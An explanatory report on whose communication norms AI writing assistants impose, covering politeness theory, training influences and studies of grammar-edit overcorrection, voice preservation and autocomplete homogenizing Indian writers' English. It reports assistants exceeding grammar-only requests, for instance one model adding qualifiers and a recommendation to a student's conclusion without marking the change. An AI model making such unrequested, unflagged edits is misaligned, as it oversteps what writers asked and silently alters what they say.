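# Whose communication norms should AI writing assistants apply to their users' writing?

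## How a writing assistant comes to apply a norm, and whose norm it could be

An AI writing assistant is software that completes, drafts, rewrites or comments on a person's text. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce and rewrite language. Whenever an assistant changes the wording of a message, it applies a communication norm, a shared expectation about how something should be said rather than what is said. These norms differ between countries, workplaces and even pairs of colleagues, and writers seldom tell the assistant which one to follow.

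Suppose an employee, Sam, writes to a manager, Dana:

> Hi Dana, I need Thursday and Friday off. My sister is moving and I'm helping her. Priya can take the Friday call. Thanks, Sam

Sam asks an assistant to make this "more professional", and gets back something like:

> Dear Dana, I hope you are well. I would like to request leave on Thursday and Friday, as I will be assisting my sister with her relocation. If it is convenient for you, Priya would be able to cover the Friday call. I apologize for any inconvenience. Kind regards, Sam

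The rewrite keeps the dates, the reason and the plan for the call. But it replaces "I need", which announces a plan, with "I would like to request", which leaves the decision to Dana, and its apology treats two days off as a burden. It also adds hedges, words that weaken a claim or soften a request ("if it is convenient", "would be able to"). And it shifts the register, the variety of language that suits a setting, from casual to formal ("helping" becomes "assisting" and "moving" becomes "relocation"). As a result, Dana may get a different idea of how Sam sees their relationship.

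LLMs can word the same request very differently. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, used three models to draft workplace emails, including a last-minute request for leave to attend a friend's wedding. One draft told the supervisor that missing the event was "truly not an option for me". The other draft in the pair apologized for the interruption, called the writer "deeply sorry" and "humbly" asked for permission. The researchers chose pairs for maximum contrast, so an ordinary user would rarely see a gap this wide.

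### Politeness as a calculation

The best-known account of how people decide how polite to be comes from the anthropologists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and reissued it in 1987. They start from face, the public self-image that people try to protect, for themselves and for others, when they talk. People want others to like and approve of them (positive face) and to leave them free to act (negative face). A request threatens negative face because it asks the hearer to do or allow something.

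Speakers have two main ways to soften the threat. Positive politeness shows liking or closeness, through compliments, say, or interest in the other person. Negative politeness shows that the speaker does not want to impose, through hedges, indirect phrasing and apologies. Speakers can also state the request baldly, drop a hint, or keep quiet. Brown and Levinson held that the choice depends on the weight of the threat:

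W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, as their culture ranks it. Each takes a value from 1 up to some small number. On a scale of 1 to 5, two of Sam's possible requests might come out as follows (the values are invented for illustration):

| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days off, with cover arranged, from Dana, Sam's manager for six years | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
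| Three weeks off in the busiest month, from a new department head whom Sam has met once | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |

The greater the weight, the more a speaker needs to soften what they say. Most readers would expect an apology and a few hedges at a weight of 13, but Sam's plain note will probably do at 6.

An assistant that receives only the text of the first message can get some idea of R, since the message mentions two days and a colleague who can take the call, but almost none of D or P. If it writes for a distance of 4, the message will be as polite as a request that weighs 9 should be, when the real weight is 6. Dana may then wonder why Sam has become distant, or whether the two days are a bigger problem than they seem. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, warn that people may similarly take hedged praise as less favourable than the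 speaker meant it.

Brown and Levinson presented their model as universal, a claim that Japanese linguists in particular have disputed. Even if the model is universal, the values in its formula depend on local judgement. People learn how much a manager's rank counts, and how large a favour two days off is, in a particular society and a particular office, so an assistant needs some source for these values.

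### Where the values come from

The earliest source of an assistant's norms is its training text. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. The resulting base model continues in whatever style the opening suggests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model continues with what reads like a news item on an executive order. Similarly, given the opening of a leave request, a base model should continue in the style of the leave requests in its training text. That text presumably contains many letter templates and business-writing guides but few notes between colleagues who have worked together for six years, since people rarely publish such notes.

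Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it is more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, the raters' preferences about wording shape how the model writes.

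*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative raters and almost entirely English data among the weaknesses of one such procedure. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports that technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so raters and users may have different expectations of English. Reward models add their own distortions. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 of them on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and all 17 predicted preferences less accurately for the African American Language versions. The average drop in accuracy was small, at 0.04, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

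The company that builds the product also adds software between the user and the model. This software constructs the prompts and manages the system prompt (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A system prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies every request and that the user normally does not see. It can be very short. To produce sets of answers in different tones, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash one-line instructions such as "You are a very professional assistant."

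Models may respond to such lines more strongly than people would. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a task psychologists had earlier given to people, which was to choose what a speaker would tell a friend about, for example, a bad cake. Instructions to be informative, or to make the friend feel good, shifted the models' answers in a predictable direction, and much further than the same goals had shifted people's. One sentence from a product team, which a human secretary might take as a mild hint, can therefore change the tone of every message that passes through the product.

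Defaults also vary by model and language. Sakai and colleagues scored drafts from three models for indirectness, apologies and similar markers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored lowest in both English and Japanese, below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three used more of these markers when prompted in Japanese than in English. An employer that switches supplier may change the tone of its staff's email without intending to.

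The last layer is the user's own request, which could override much of the rest but is often too vague to do so. "Make it professional" doesn't specify a reader, a relationship or a country, so the earlier layers supply them. A request such as "Dana and I have worked together for six years, keep it short and friendly" would give the assistant the distance that the formula needs. But even when a request is narrow, the model may change more than the user asked. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that LLMs told to make minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31 to 56%.

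### Whether preference training favours formal and courteous text

The evidence offers some support, though less than one might expect, for many users' suspicion that the raters are to blame for the stiff tone of machine-edited prose.

In some collections of comparisons, raters lean towards formality. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 pairs of answers from the MultiPref dataset, for which experts, non-experts and an LLM had each picked the better answer. A second LLM marked which answer in each pair used more formal language. The formality score, which runs from −1 to 1, is how far the two sets of choices agreed beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs to which the comparison applied. It was 0.10 to 0.13 for the human raters and 0.17 for the LLM rater. If every pair differed in formality, a score of 0.10 would mean that raters chose the more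 formal answer 55% of the time instead of 50%. The score for longer answers was roughly three times as high.

Elsewhere the preference turns round. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for features that predict which answer wins. For each feature they fitted the equation

Pr(answer A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the sum into a probability. With length held constant, β shows what the feature itself is worth. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects, a neutral and formal tone raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 percentage points. Among Reddit users, informal language or slang raised it by 7. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, also strongly preferred an informal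 tone. The PRISM figure needs some care, since the feature combines formality with the avoidance of partisan language, and someone who talks to a machine about abortion may value the second far more than the first. Developers often mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues point out that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways.

The case is weaker still for courtesy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.007) between the number of politeness markers in an answer and whether raters chose it. Zhao and Hawkins asked people and LLMs to write short feedback on performances such as a piano recital, and had 156 judges compare the results. The judges chose the LLM's version in 66% of trials. The LLMs used more formal wording ("excellent" where people wrote "awesome") and more negative politeness than people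 did when the feedback was good, which is when people drop it. But the politeness strategies in the chosen and rejected answers did not differ significantly, so the judges may have preferred the LLMs' feedback for some other reason.

A slight preference might still have a large effect, because training repeats it many thousands of times. Juzek and Ward tried to show this for vocabulary. They compared the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model and found that the tuned one used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often when it continued scientific abstracts. They then asked 400 people, nine in ten of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between abstracts with more and fewer of the words that the tuned version uses more often. After exclusions, participants preferred the abstracts with more of these words by 52.4% to 47.6%. The preference is real but tiny, and the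 study did not train a model on these choices, so it remains an inference that such a small preference leads to large overuse.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a clearer case of transfer. It applied DPO to a model that describes images, using another LLM's ratings as the preferences. On one test, "seem(s) to (be)" rose from 82 occurrences to 315. These hedges are about the contents of a picture rather than whether a boss might mind, but they show that a judge's verbal habits can pass into the model it trains. Human raters may well push the other way. In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

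Comparisons of models before and after tuning also disagree. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model came closest to the range of human styles in English, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result for Llama. But *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no statistically significant change in any of four pairs of base and tuned models, and concluded that tuning does not worsen the divergence from human style. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure rose by 1,194% in one pair and fell by 14% in another, and a test on data this noisy could easily miss a real effect.

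Murthy and colleagues trained two models on two different sets of preferences. Training on the set that stresses harmlessness made both models give more weight to the listener's feelings, but the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of preferences. Both starting models had already been instruction-tuned by their makers, so the result doesn't separate the influence of the original training text from that of the earlier tuning. Together, these studies make preference training one plausible source of the formal tone, but leave much of it to be explained by the training text and the product's instructions.

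A politeness test can also reflect one culture's norms and miss another's. Under taarof, an Iranian etiquette, people are expected to decline an offer before accepting it, and to insist on paying when a taxi driver says the ride is free. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3's replies to such scenes through a standard politeness classifier, which labelled 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite. Only 41.7% did what Persian custom requires. But DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6% correct when the researchers presented the same scenes in Persian, and preference training on taarof examples improved Llama 3 considerably. A model can hold several norms at once, and the language of the prompt or further tuning affects which one it applies.

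### Four forms of help

How much this affects a writer depends partly on whether they can see the change and refuse it, which varies a good deal between forms of help.

Writers can refuse a norm most easily when it comes as a warning. The assistant tells Sam that "I need" may sound abrupt but leaves any change to Sam, who can see the norm and disagree with it. A nervous writer may still change the phrase, even if Dana would never have found it abrupt.

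Autocomplete suggests the next few words as a person types. Sam sees each suggestion and can easily refuse it by typing on. The combined effect is hard to see, because nobody shows Sam the twenty accepted phrases together and asks whether the email still sounds right.

When an assistant rewrites Sam's draft, Sam can compare the result with the original, which is a protection if the software marks its changes. Many rewrites arrive as clean text, however. Sam must then find the differences unaided, and will often have to accept or reject all the changes together, so that keeping a corrected typo means also keeping an unwanted apology.

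A full draft gives the writer the least to compare it with. Gmail and Outlook can both produce an email from a short prompt, so the user has no earlier version that shows how they would have written it. The assistant chooses the greeting, the degree of apology and the order of the points before the writer has thought about any of them. Sam can edit the draft, but to reject its norm as a whole he would have to start again from an empty page, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

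### Five possible answers to "whose norm?"

If an assistant must apply some norm to Sam's email, at least five candidates have a claim.

The norm could be the writer's own. Sam's name is on the message, and Sam will answer for it and has information about Dana that no software has. How to address a colleague also seems like a decision for the speaker.

One argument for applying the reader's norm is that messages are meant to affect readers. If Dana comes from a workplace where a bare "I need" is an insult, Sam's good intentions will not help much. Sakai and colleagues cite research in which breaches of such norms damaged working relationships.

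An institution can also claim the right to decide which norms the assistant applies. A hospital, court or bank bears the consequences of what its staff write in its name, and a house style saves employees from guessing what is acceptable. This argument is strongest for letters to the public and weaker for notes between colleagues.

An assistant could also apply the dominant standard, the formal English of business guides and job applications. This standard favours people who grew up with it, but strangers on different continents can use it to communicate, and many readers will judge a writer by it, whether or not they should. An assistant that withheld it could leave less privileged writers worse off.

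The toolmaker's claim rests on the need for a default, since most users never specify a norm. The toolmaker can observe how a default works over millions of messages and correct it for everyone at once, which Sam, Dana and their employer cannot do.

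## Writers who ask only for grammar corrections

Sam's note to Dana contains no grammatical errors, so if Sam asks an assistant to correct its grammar, the assistant should return the note unchanged. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections is asking the assistant to apply the rules of standard English, and tone, politeness and word choice remain up to the writer. If the assistant changes those, it is applying a norm that the writer didn't ask for.

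Researchers who build grammar correctors distinguish two jobs. As *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) explains, minimal-edit correction repairs grammar, spelling and punctuation and keeps the original phrasing, while fluency correction may also swap words and restructure sentences until the text sounds native. In minimal editing, a change to text that was already correct is an overcorrection. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that the standard tests treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. The usual score is

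F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

where P is the share of the corrector's changes that the text needed and R is the share of the errors that it fixed. Take a text with ten errors. A corrector that fixes six of them and touches nothing else scores 0.88. One that fixes all ten but also makes ten unnecessary changes scores 0.56.

LLMs tend to behave like the second corrector. When told only to correct grammatical errors, they routinely mix necessary fixes with optional edits for fluency, according to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026). *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* suggests this may be because the instruction states a goal without saying which edits are allowed. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* attributes it to training, which rewards models for producing likely, and therefore fluent, text.

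These scores measure unnecessary edits but don't show whether the edits matter to the writer. Abdulhai and colleagues tried to find out in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, with one experiment on people writing new essays and another on essays people had already written.

### Essays written with a lot of help

In the first experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some worked without AI, and the rest could use a chat assistant as they liked. The researchers then separated those who had used it for information or advice from those who had relied on it heavily to write the essay.

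An LLM judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or took no side. The share that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays had taken no side, about 51 in 100 heavily assisted ones would have. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. But they reported about as much satisfaction with the result, and about as much struggle, as people who wrote alone. People who had used the assistant only for information or advice gave ratings similar to those of unaided writers.

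The neutrality result is weaker evidence than it looks because the heavy users chose to rely on the assistant heavily. People with no firm opinion about money may be more likely both to delegate the essay and to take a neutral position. In one of the published sessions, a participant had the assistant set out two perspectives and then told it to reach a conclusion. The assistant replied that money was important but "not the sole determinant of happiness". That participant had delegated the opinion as well as the writing. Someone who asks for a grammar check has already decided what to say, so the second experiment is closer to their case.

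### Essays that were already finished

The second experiment used 86 essays about self-driving cars from a collection made in 2021, before LLM assistants were widely used. The writers had received expert feedback and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to three small, cheap models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku) and compared the results with the human revisions. The models received one of five instructions: revise the essay, edit it minimally, revise it for grammar, complete it from its first paragraph, or expand it. In some runs they also received the expert's feedback.

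The researchers measured changes of meaning with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model produces from texts, with similar lists for texts with related content. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted each version of an essay as a point, and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The arrows for human revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for general revisions by LLMs were longer and mostly pointed the same way.

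The researchers also counted words that a standard lexicon associates with particular emotions. In general revisions, the LLMs increased positive words by 37 to 54% and words associated with trust by 17 to 53%. Human revisers typically changed each category by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models recast arguments in more optimistic terms. But negative words also rose, by 24 to 38%, so "more emotive" may be a safer description. The lexicon also counts a word the same way whether the sentence asserts or denies it.

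LLMs cut pronouns by 31 to 56% when given the "minimal" edit instruction, but that instruction asked them to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The finding therefore doesn't show that they ignore requests for small changes.

Edits made under the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" were much closer to what was asked than those made under the "minimal" instruction, and they changed the essays much less. Measured with one embedding model, the essays shifted by 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini, compared with at least 0.24 for either model under the "minimal" instruction. Measured with another, the shift was about 0.01 when the models saw only the essay, and 0.03 to 0.04 when they also saw the expert's feedback. Some of the change in essays revised with feedback probably came from the models following its advice on how to improve the essay, which conflicts with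 a request for grammar edits.

The comparison with human revisers errs in the other direction. The revisers were authors improving their own arguments, and some added whole paragraphs. A proofreader would have changed far less, so their revisions are too loose a standard for grammar edits.

Even when the average shift is small, an individual edit can change something the writer would care about. One student had concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5-mini's grammar edit qualified this claim with "likely" and "in the near term", and added a recommendation for "continuing cautious, well-regulated testing", which the student had not suggested. None of these changes seems to be a grammar correction, though the expert's feedback may explain some of the additions if it was in the prompt.

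### One sentence, change by change

Another student argued that computers make mistakes too, and that passengers might not know how to take over in an emergency. The sentence has two faults, and GPT-5-mini's grammar edit made four changes to it:

| The student's words | GPT-5-mini's words | Does a grammar request permit the change? |
|---|---|---|
| "In these cases of an emergency" | "In some emergencies" | Partly. The phrase needs repair, but "In an emergency" would be enough, and "some" narrows the claim. |
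| "the self-driving car" | "a self-driving car" | No. Both are correct. |
| "uneducated of how to respond" | "unprepared to respond" | Partly. "Of" should be "about", but people can know how to respond and still be unprepared. |
| "redirect the car" | "correct the vehicle's course" | No. The original was correct, and the new version is more formal. |

A minimal correction would read: "In an emergency, passengers of the self-driving car may be overwhelmed or uneducated about how to respond in order to safely redirect the car." The sentence is still slightly clumsy, and a good editor might query "uneducated", which is an odd word here. But the choice of word belongs to the student, and a query would have left it with them.

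Even on a generous count, only two of GPT-5-mini's four changes were needed, so it scores 0.56, the same as the overeager corrector above. Many readers would still prefer its sentence, and this is the main argument for fluency edits. The writer gets smoother prose with no extra effort, and a teacher or employer may think better of them for it. But the student now says something slightly different about emergencies, and may not know it.

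### What embeddings can show about meaning

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used one of the same embedding models as Abdulhai and colleagues and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The study had three larger models rewrite personal stories, and measured how close each rewrite was to its original by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. Rewrites averaged 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Van Nuenen took this to confirm that the rewriting had mainly changed form rather than content.

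The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. A rewritten story can be much closer to its original than to a stranger's story and still differ from the original more than a human's revision would. Neither comparison shows whether the rewrite preserved a particular claim. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", which makes a true claim false if the real figure is 1.49. In a long text, changing one such word, or adding or removing a "not" or a "likely", will hardly change the embedding.

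Embeddings can also exaggerate a change in meaning. They respond to wording as well as content, so a formal paraphrase can move a text's embedding even if every claim stays the same. When arrows from many essays point the same way, part of the shared direction may be the models' style. Distances between embeddings can help find the texts that changed most, but someone then has to read them. The altered conclusion about self-driving cars is better evidence of a change in meaning than any of the distances, although a few published examples can't show how often such changes happen.

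### Asking the assistant to keep the writer's voice

A writer who finds that a bare request leaves too much open could add a restriction. Van Nuenen tested this on 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken interviews. Each model rewrote each story three times, with one prompt to improve it while preserving its meaning, one simply to rewrite it, and one to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

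The study compared originals and rewrites on 13 markers of style, such as contractions, first-person pronouns, commas, length of words and variety of vocabulary. For each marker it calculated Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, which makes different markers comparable. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. These are the averages across the 13 markers, ignoring direction:

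| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Under the first prompt, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. When a teenager wrote "I can't stop crying" after a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "can't" to "cannot". First-person pronouns fell by only 9%, far less than the drop in pronouns that Abdulhai and colleagues found, perhaps because it is hard to tell a story about oneself without them.

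The instruction to preserve voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. It shrank the increases in emotional words and word length by about 55%, but shrank the losses of first-person pronouns and of small grammatical words such as "the" and "of" by only 10 to 15%. Writers who want to keep their first-person pronouns may have to restore them by hand.

Asking Claude to preserve voice partly backfired. The spread of styles among its rewritten stories narrowed by 9% when it was asked simply to improve them and by 16% when it was asked to preserve voice. One narrator described worrying about a stranger online who used the name "disgusting trash". Told to preserve the narrator's voice, Claude added "Something inside me shifted." It seems to have treated the instruction as a request for a more expressive voice.

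None of the three prompts asked only for grammar corrections, and a person who asks for an improved story should expect it to change. The study is better evidence on whether a restriction works once a model has permission to rewrite, and it found that restrictions help somewhat. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) likewise report, from over 880,000 texts, that content survives while styles converge. The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when simply asked to improve them than either of the others did when told to preserve the voice, so the choice of product can matter more than the wording of the request.

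### Whether writers can edit their own style back in

Assistants might not need to hold back if writers can repair the text afterwards. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people on tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. The participants wrote some pieces alone. For others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

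The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to recognize authors. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' unaided writing and away from the typical LLM draft. But the edited texts were still much closer in style to LLM drafts than to what the same people wrote alone. They were also more similar to one another than the unaided texts were.

On average, however, the participants rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written themselves. When asked how they would like to handle such tasks in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a draft, 20 chose to write alone, and 3 chose to use the draft unedited.

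The measure, rather than the participants, may have been wrong. Baumler and colleagues chose the best of six style models for their data, but it ranked a text's true author first among 81 candidates only 45% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, so the model detects something personal but misses a lot. It also had only two unaided texts per person, and those came from different tasks than the edited ones. The researchers accept that they may have underestimated how well people recovered their style.

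The edits suggest that people cared about some features and not others. Participants changed "assistance" to "help" and "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling, and added religious language to eulogies. They may have left other features alone because they didn't notice them or didn't mind them. The researchers consider a tool that would flag the remaining traces of LLM style, but warn that it could intrude on users' autonomy by prescribing what it means to sound like themselves.

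### Whether accepting an edit means agreeing to it

The argument that writers who are content with the result have not been wronged is fairly persuasive for people who ask for a draft and then work on it. They know that a machine wrote the first version, they have looked at the style, and most would do it again. Even the heavy users in the essay experiment, who could tell that the text was not in their voice, seem to have accepted the tradeoff. However, Baumler and colleagues excluded people who never edited any of their drafts, the most passive users, whose acceptance is the hardest to interpret.

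The argument is much weaker for grammar requests. On most philosophical accounts of consent, people can agree only to changes they know about, and a writer who asks only for grammar corrections has a reason not to look for other changes. If Sam asks for a more professional email, Sam will probably check how the new one sounds. But if Sam asks for a grammar check and gets back a page with no changes marked, Sam will naturally assume that any differences are corrected mistakes. A student who sends off the essay about self-driving cars has accepted "in the near term" only by not deleting it, and has probably never considered the phrase.

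Some writers want more than they ask for. Someone learning English may say "grammar" and mean "make this sound as if a native speaker wrote it". An assistant that fixed the prepositions but left every unidiomatic phrase would serve that person poorly. The standard tests of minimal editing use learners' texts, but the experiments on how writers feel about the results did not include learners. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited native speakers living in the United States, and Baumler and colleagues required fluent English. It is still unknown how often learners welcome the extra changes, or how often they would refuse them if they could see them.

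Some methods can reduce edits that the user didn't request. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has one LLM produce several corrections of the same text and keeps only the edits that enough of them share. The model should fix a real error the same way almost every time, while its optional changes vary more. The method needs no retraining, and raising the threshold makes it keep fewer edits. It will do less to prevent optional changes that the model makes nearly every time, such as expanding "can't" to "cannot", because enough of the corrections will share them.

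The simplest remedy may be for the assistant to correct the errors, mark each correction, and list fluency changes separately as suggestions that take effect only if the writer accepts them. The learner could then accept all the suggestions, and the student could keep "redirect the car".

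## Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested autocomplete on Indian and American writers and concluded that it leads Indians to write more like Americans. They reached this conclusion even though writers can refuse each suggestion, which should make autocomplete one of the safest forms of help for anyone who wants to keep their own style.

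### The experiment

The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All had always lived in the country where they were born. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans wrote with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words at a time. The others wrote without suggestions.

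The model's instructions gave the topic but no country. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival always Christmas, though it adapted once a writer had typed something Indian. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with newer models in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), so the numbers below are for an older product.

The main measure of use was AI reliance, the share of the finished text that came from the assistant:

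AI reliance = characters from suggestions / all characters in the finished text

An email of 400 characters, of which 200 came from accepted suggestions, scores 0.5. If the writer accepts a phrase and later deletes it, the phrase no longer counts. These are the averages per text:

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliance | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
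| Time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 99 seconds (35%) | 71 seconds (30%) |

The gaps in reliance and acceptance are statistically significant but small. Earlier research suggests they arise partly because suggestions are more useful to people writing in a second language.

### Whether Americans gained more

Agarwal and colleagues state that the suggestions made Americans more efficient than Indians. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which Indians saved more time, although the difference was not statistically significant.

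The claim is based on a different measure, the number of words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Among texts with up to seven accepted suggestions, Indians scored significantly lower. But suppose two people both write 0.3 words per second, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six. The first scores 0.10 and the second 0.05, even if the suggestions sped both of them up by the same amount. The measure also uses a writer's total speed rather than the increase from suggestions, so people who write more slowly without help, as the Indians did, will tend to score lower.

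The researchers also report that Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of texts and Americans in 59.4%, and infer that the suggestions suited Indians less well. They tested this gap by drawing 100 random resamples of the data and treating the results as 100 separate observations. With enough resamples, almost any gap will look statistically significant on such a test. The percentages varied by four or five points from one resample to the next, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. People who accept more suggestions also have more opportunities to modify one. The experiment gives good evidence that autocomplete saved both groups time, but little evidence that it served Indians worse.

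### Two tests of convergence

To test whether the two groups' writing became more alike, the researchers first turned each text into an embedding and compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did, a small to medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.44).

They then trained a simple classifier to guess from a text's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. On the leave requests alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% without assistance to 60% with it, only slightly better than the 55% or so it would get by always guessing the larger group.

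The email result is the most relevant to manners, because a request for leave contains fewer clues such as the name of a dish or a festival. The researchers also tried to rule out such clues by training the classifier on random portions of each embedding, some as short as 12 of its 3,072 numbers. Accuracy still fell when writers had suggestions. This is a weaker check than the emails, because each number usually reflects a mixture of features, so even a small random portion can contain some information about content.

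The evidence is weaker than both tests make it look. The similarity test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, but only 118 people wrote the texts, and each text appears in dozens of pairs. The email test used just 53 unaided and 65 assisted emails. Both tests also used the same texts and embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be. Some convergence is still likely, because people who accept phrases from the same source will tend to share some of them.

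### Whether the drift was towards American writing

The rise in similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 could reflect a change in either group's writing, or in both. To infer the direction of change, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided texts. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing (d = 0.22) and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). The second effect falls below the threshold for a small effect, and *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites the experiment as showing negligible movement of American writing toward Indian writing. But 0.12 is more than half of 0.22, and the researchers report no test of whether the two effects differ.

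Indian writers' texts also contained more of the model's words, which could explain why their writing shifted more. The researchers anticipate this objection and argue that higher reliance is itself a cultural difference, and that adjusting for it would hide the harm. This reply holds for autocomplete's practical effect on Indian writing, but it is weaker on whose norm the model applies, since a neutral model would also change its heaviest users' writing most. Indian writers relied on the model about 1.3 times as much as American writers, while their writing shifted about 1.8 times as much. By this rough comparison, reliance may not explain the whole difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle it.

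The suggestions may also have drawn both groups towards the model's own style. Americans who used them wrote more like one another (d = 0.33), as did Indians (d = 0.26), and the two increases in similarity did not differ significantly. The experiment did not compare their writing with texts that GPT-4o wrote alone, which would have helped to distinguish an American style from a machine style.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the email suggestions made Indians more or less deferential to their bosses, because the researchers left the emails out of their close reading of the texts. They worry that Western suggestions could make email too direct and informal for workplaces with a strict hierarchy. But the most common suggestions for the leave request included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are, if anything, stiff.

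#### Grammar and vocabulary

The convergence would be much less troubling if the Indian texts had contained more mistakes and the suggestions had simply removed them. To check this, the researchers ran all the texts through LanguageTool, a grammar checker with more than 6,000 rules, with its spelling rules switched off because they flag Indian names as errors. Suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, and only the American reduction was statistically significant, so grammar correction is unlikely to explain the drift. More fluent phrasing might still explain it. One unaided writer said of Diwali, the festival of lights, "We lighten our houses", which is grammatical but probably isn't what the writer meant. A suggestion to write "We light up our houses" instead would make the text more fluent without changing the number of grammatical errors.

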